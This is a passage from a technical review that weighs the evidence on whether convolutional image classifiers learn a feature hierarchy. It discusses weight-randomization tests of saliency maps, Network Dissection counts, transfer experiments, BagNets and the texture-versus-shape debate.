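Hedström and colleagues then tested how consistently each version behaves under small and large disturbances. One of the revised versions did best in all 16 comparisons, but often by less than the reported uncertainty, and no version scored above 0.74, where 1 is a perfect score.

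Using the test only as a yes-or-no check, as Binder and colleagues advise, requires a threshold for how much a saliency map must change. Every method tested changed at least slightly, so without a threshold they all pass, including guided backpropagation. Setting one brings back the problem of choosing a similarity measure.

### What "independent of the weights" covers

Adebayo and colleagues write that some widely used methods are independent of both the model's parameters and its training data. That claim is too strong for guided backpropagation, whose maps visibly changed in their label test. Nie and colleagues also found that early-layer weights affect how sharp the maps are and how much background they show. Sixt and colleagues claim only that the explanations are independent of the parameters of later layers.

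The narrower claim fits the evidence for ordinary ReLU networks that classify photographs. But guided backpropagation on a network with entirely random weights may still produce a picture that a viewer can't distinguish from the trained network's picture. The viewer can then infer little from the picture about what the trained network learned, even if some pixels have changed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Adebayo and colleagues with showing that the deconvnet also fails the weight test, but the deconvnet is not among the methods their paper lists. The evidence for this claim comes from experiments by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues.

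### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Randomizing the weights has become a standard check despite the criticism. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the established measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model. Some researchers have adapted it to address the known problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes all the layers and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather predictions, uses five sets of random weights and also compares every map with the input, which helps show whether two maps are alike only because both resemble the input.

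Other versions of this test are less convincing. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, treats a drop in the average strength of its saliency scores as confirmation that they depend on learned weights. But random weights can make every derivative smaller without changing which areas stand out. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random. Because ten layers are a smaller share of a deeper network, the results are hard to compare across networks of different depths.

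Researchers still study methods that fail the test. Hedström and colleagues included guided backpropagation in their 2024 benchmark. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) presents a new method, SplitLRP, whose maps barely changed when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a use for modified backpropagation that better suits its limitations. They compare pictures made from successive layers to find where an error arises. In one case, the features of a pair of sunglasses remained prominent throughout, but the network had overemphasized atypical details such as the legs. This comparison tracks which parts of the image pass through the network without treating a pixel's brightness as its contribution to the class score.

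## What the evidence says about a hierarchy of features

If a deconvnet picture hardly depends on the chosen unit, it is poor evidence of what that unit detects. Researchers concluded from such pictures that convolutional networks learn a hierarchy of features, and that conclusion could still be right. It combines four claims: units in later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns, tolerate more variation in those patterns, relate more closely to the classes, and build on the features of earlier layers.

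The architecture of any convolutional network guarantees weak versions of most properties of a feature hierarchy, even if all the weights are random. Receptive fields grow with depth, pooling gives some tolerance to small shifts, and every layer computes its output from the layer below. Evidence for a learned hierarchy has to show more than these properties.

### Zeiler and Fergus's reading of the layers

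Zeiler and Fergus described the projections from their redesigned network as follows:

| Layer | What the projections seemed to show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours | – |
| 3 | Textures | Mesh patterns, text |
| 4 | Patterns more specific to a class | Dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses | Keyboards, dogs |

The image patches printed beside the projections don't depend on the backward pass. If all nine patches for a map show dog faces, that suggests the map responds to something dog faces have in common. But a fifth-layer patch in this network is 139 pixels wide and a second-layer patch only 27, so the fifth-layer patch is more likely to contain a whole object, even if the map responds to only a small part of it.

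Zeiler and Fergus tested tolerance by shifting, scaling and rotating five photographs and measuring how much the features changed. Small transformations had a dramatic effect on the first layer and a smaller one on the seventh. The network's output was stable under shifts and scaling, but generally not under rotation. The test does not rely on projections, so it supports the claim about tolerance directly. But they report no comparison with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the tolerance comes from training and how much from pooling.

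They also projected each map's strongest activation at various stages of training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tracked features during training, but it counted the concepts that fifth-layer units matched in an AlexNet trained on scenes instead of using projections. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, which is roughly one pass through the data. Fifth-layer units showed no sign of generally becoming texture detectors first. The two results are compatible if detectors appear early and then keep changing, and some did change, including one unit that detected roads before it detected cars.

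### Larger regions and more complex concepts

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured how much of its receptive field a unit uses. They took the photographs that activated the unit most, covered an 11-pixel patch at each of about 5,000 positions, and recorded how the activation changed. They then centred the maps of these changes on the unit's position and averaged them. The table gives average widths in pixels for two networks of the same design, one trained on 205 kinds of scene and the other on ImageNet.

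| Layer | Theoretical width | Scene network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

Units in later layers respond to larger regions of the image, but these regions grow much more slowly than the theoretical receptive fields. By the fifth layer, the measured region is 70 pixels wide and covers only 13% of the area that could affect the unit. A region that size can contain a dog's face but, in many photographs, not the whole dog, so saying that layer 5 responds to "whole objects" may be an overstatement. The measured widths could be too low, though, because covering one small patch can miss evidence that also appears elsewhere in the image.

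Zhou and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label what the 60 image regions that most activated each unit had in common. In both networks, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. Object parts were most common around the fourth layer of the ImageNet network, which fits Zeiler and Fergus's reading. These results exclude about 40% of the units in each layer because too many of their regions didn't fit the label.

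The Network Dissection study gives exact counts for a scene-trained AlexNet, based on descriptions that people wrote and other people approved:

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
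| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units, of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

From layer 1 to layer 5, the share of interpretable units that respond to colours or textures falls from 96% to 18%, while the share that respond to objects rises from 4% to 59%. This is probably the best evidence that later layers respond to more complex things, and it was obtained without the deconvnet.

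However, layer 2 has 22 object units and no part units, and parts remain rare throughout, so the counts don't fit a neat progression from textures to parts to objects. One reason may be that the network was trained to recognize scenes, and the parts of a scene are objects. The object labels are also less reliable in early layers. Raters' average approval of the descriptions for object units was 68% in layer 2 and 90% in layer 5.

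Even a reliable label can suggest more than the unit detects. Network Dissection reports that after an ImageNet network was retrained on scenes, 117 of its 256 fifth-layer units matched a different concept. One unit that had matched white dogs now matched waterfalls. The old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 of these units, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18, but were similar kinds of object for only 13. Some "dog" units may have been responding to a colour or texture that dogs have, although retraining could also have changed what they responded to.

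### Closer to the classes

Zeiler and Fergus measured how useful each layer is for classification by keeping the trained layers fixed and training a linear classifier on the output of one layer at a time. They used two collections of labelled photographs other than ImageNet, after removing the few overlapping images from their ImageNet training set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Features from layer | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
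|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

The later layers make classes easier to separate, though on Caltech-101 the improvement stops at layer 5. They also use fewer values, with 4,096 in the seventh layer compared with about 290,000 in the first layer's pooled maps. Fewer values are easier to learn from when there are only 60 training images per class, so the improvement may slightly exaggerate how much better the features are. We can't tell from the classifiers' scores what the features look like, since a layer full of excellent fur detectors could score well on dogs.

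Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how much each layer depends on the classes it was trained for. They split ImageNet's classes into two random halves and trained a network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognize the other half's classes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly when they copied three layers and more when they copied four to seven.

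With all seven layers copied, accuracy dropped by about 8 percentage points, and by 25 points when the classes were split into man-made and natural things. Later features are therefore more specialized for their original classes, as we would expect if the features form a hierarchy. This specialization explains most of the drop in layers 6 and 7, but the drop in the middle layers had a different cause, related to how the layers work together.

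The scene network provides more evidence that the training task shapes the later units. It was trained only with scene labels, but Zhou and colleagues found 15 fifth-layer units that detect buildings, nine that detect people and six that detect lamps. The number of units for each kind of object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). But 115 of the 256 units detected no object, so Zhou and colleagues don't rule out that the network also uses textures or parts.

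To test what the network needs, they also removed regions from correctly classified photographs, starting with those that mattered least, until the predicted label changed. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs. Beds are evidently good evidence for "bedroom", though this doesn't show that the signal passes through the units labelled "bed".

### A dog's face or a collection of its parts

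A unit that responds to dog faces may not represent a face as eyes above a nose. Suppose the layer below has an "eye" map and a "nose" map, each with an upper and a lower position. Unit A adds up eyes and noses wherever they are. Unit B has weights of 1 for an upper eye and a lower nose, and −1 for a lower eye and an upper nose. After the ReLU, their activations are:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
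| Eye above nose | 2 | 2 |
| Nose above eye | 2 | 0 |

A unit that responds to faces might detect eyes and a nose in any position, or it might require the eyes to be above the nose. Only the second kind of unit represents an arrangement. A convolutional filter has separate weights for each position and could learn either rule. Nearly every photograph of a face has the eyes above the nose, so the same nine photographs could activate both kinds of unit most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus say their pictures show "compositionality", but neither the pictures nor the classifiers show which kind of unit the network learned. Their experiment with covered eyes and noses doesn't show this either.

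Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use large-scale arrangement at all. A BagNet computes features for each small patch separately, turns them into class scores with a linear classifier, and averages the scores:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c^{\top} f(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is one of $N$ patches and $f$ is a convolutional network that sees only that patch. The order of the patches makes no difference to the sum. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. With 33 × 33 pixels, it was 87.6%.

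The patches with the most evidence for a class were sometimes odd. The BagNets often recognized a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people like to pose for photos holding their catch.

This shows that a network doesn't need large-scale arrangement to classify ImageNet photographs fairly well. To find out whether ordinary networks use it, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves the local features but not their positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognize. Brendel and Bethge also covered several patches of a photograph, one at a time and together. In VGG-16, the effect of covering the patches together was close to the sum of their individual effects when they were more than 30 pixels apart, much as in a BagNet.

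VGG-16 and the BagNets also rely on similar parts of the image. Covering the 100 small patches that a BagNet ranked highest lowered VGG-16's probability for its top class to 0.151 on average. Covering the patches that VGG-16's own saliency maps ranked highest lowered it only to 0.369.

Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined distant parts more strongly, so they are less like a bag of patches. A BagNet can also learn how parts are arranged within a patch, and a patch 33 pixels wide may be large enough to hold an eye or even a small face. The experiments are therefore evidence against arrangements of large parts, but not against all composition.

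### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, name deconvnet pictures among the evidence for what they call the shape hypothesis, the idea that networks combine edges into increasingly complex shapes. They tested it with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The shape bias is

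$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ counts answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

All four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape. AlexNet, the subject of many of the visualizations from 2013 to 2016, came closest to an even split.

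The bias toward texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the repainted version. A convolutional network can therefore learn to rely on shape, but training does little to encourage this when local clues are enough.

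Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test favoured texture. The borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that some of the shapes and textures are ambiguous and that all 1,280 images come from only 160 shape images and 48 texture images.

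Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. With the finer grid, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained by modern methods kept 62%. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

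The comparison is uneven because the smoothing was milder than the shuffling. By the researchers' own measures, a filter nearly identical to the one used for smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the tiles, which may distort a network's response, as a grey square can.

The disagreement is partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and Burgert and colleagues might call the same clue local shape. The two studies agree fairly well on the point that matters most for the hierarchy claim. The basic ResNet-50 lost little when the 3 × 3 shuffle rearranged tiles about 75 pixels wide, so it didn't depend much on how an object's large parts fit together.

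*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that information about shape can remain in a network's middle layers even when texture determines the output. A network can therefore have units that respond to complex shapes and still have a texture bias in its final answer.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi and Konkle, 2025) describes a test closer to the example with eyes and noses. It uses pairs of images made from the same local pieces, arranged to show two different objects. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both. Local texture alone can't distinguish the two images, so success requires sensitivity to arrangement, and the test doesn't force a choice between shape and texture. A model's score predicts how it does on other measures that depend on shape,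 such as robustness to noise. Doshi and Konkle argue that better vision systems should combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts.

### Connections between layers

The claim that features form a hierarchy is nearly as well supported without the deconvnet pictures. Measured receptive fields, unit labels, transfer experiments and linear classifiers support the view that later layers respond to larger patterns and more complex concepts, and relate more closely to classes. The invariance test gives some support for greater tolerance in those layers. But without the pictures, the reading of particular maps, such as the one that seemed to respond to grass, becomes doubtful, and so does the idea that the last convolutional layer assembles whole objects from their parts.

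A control experiment by Yosinski and colleagues comes closer than any of this evidence to showing how a later unit uses earlier ones. They froze the first layers of a trained network, reset the rest to random weights, and retrained those on the same classes. With one or two frozen layers, the network did as well as the original, but with three to six it did worse, especially with four or five. They infer that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training in a way that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. The middle layers therefore depend on one another's specific features. The experiment doesn't show whether that dependence involves features such as eyes, noses and faces.

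To establish that, a researcher would have to find the units that feed a dog-face unit, check that their weights favour an arrangement with eyes above a nose, and then silence or move the "eye" signal to see whether the dog-face unit's response falls. Olah and colleagues' work on GoogLeNet, which traced separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, provides this kind of evidence, but only for particular units rather than whole layers.

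*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measures how much each channel contributes to a network's output. In later layers, the contributions came from a smaller share of the channels, which fits the idea that units become more selective. But a channel's effect on the output doesn't show how the channel combines its inputs.

Researchers still infer hierarchies from pictures. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compares two pictures of an aircraft, one computed up to a hidden layer of a vision transformer and one for the whole network. The windows are visible only in the second, so the paper concludes that they are a feature of the later layers. The method passes a basic check, since its pictures contain no information when the network is random. But the earlier layers may already detect the windows' edges and the later layers may only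 give them more weight, which would produce much the same pictures.
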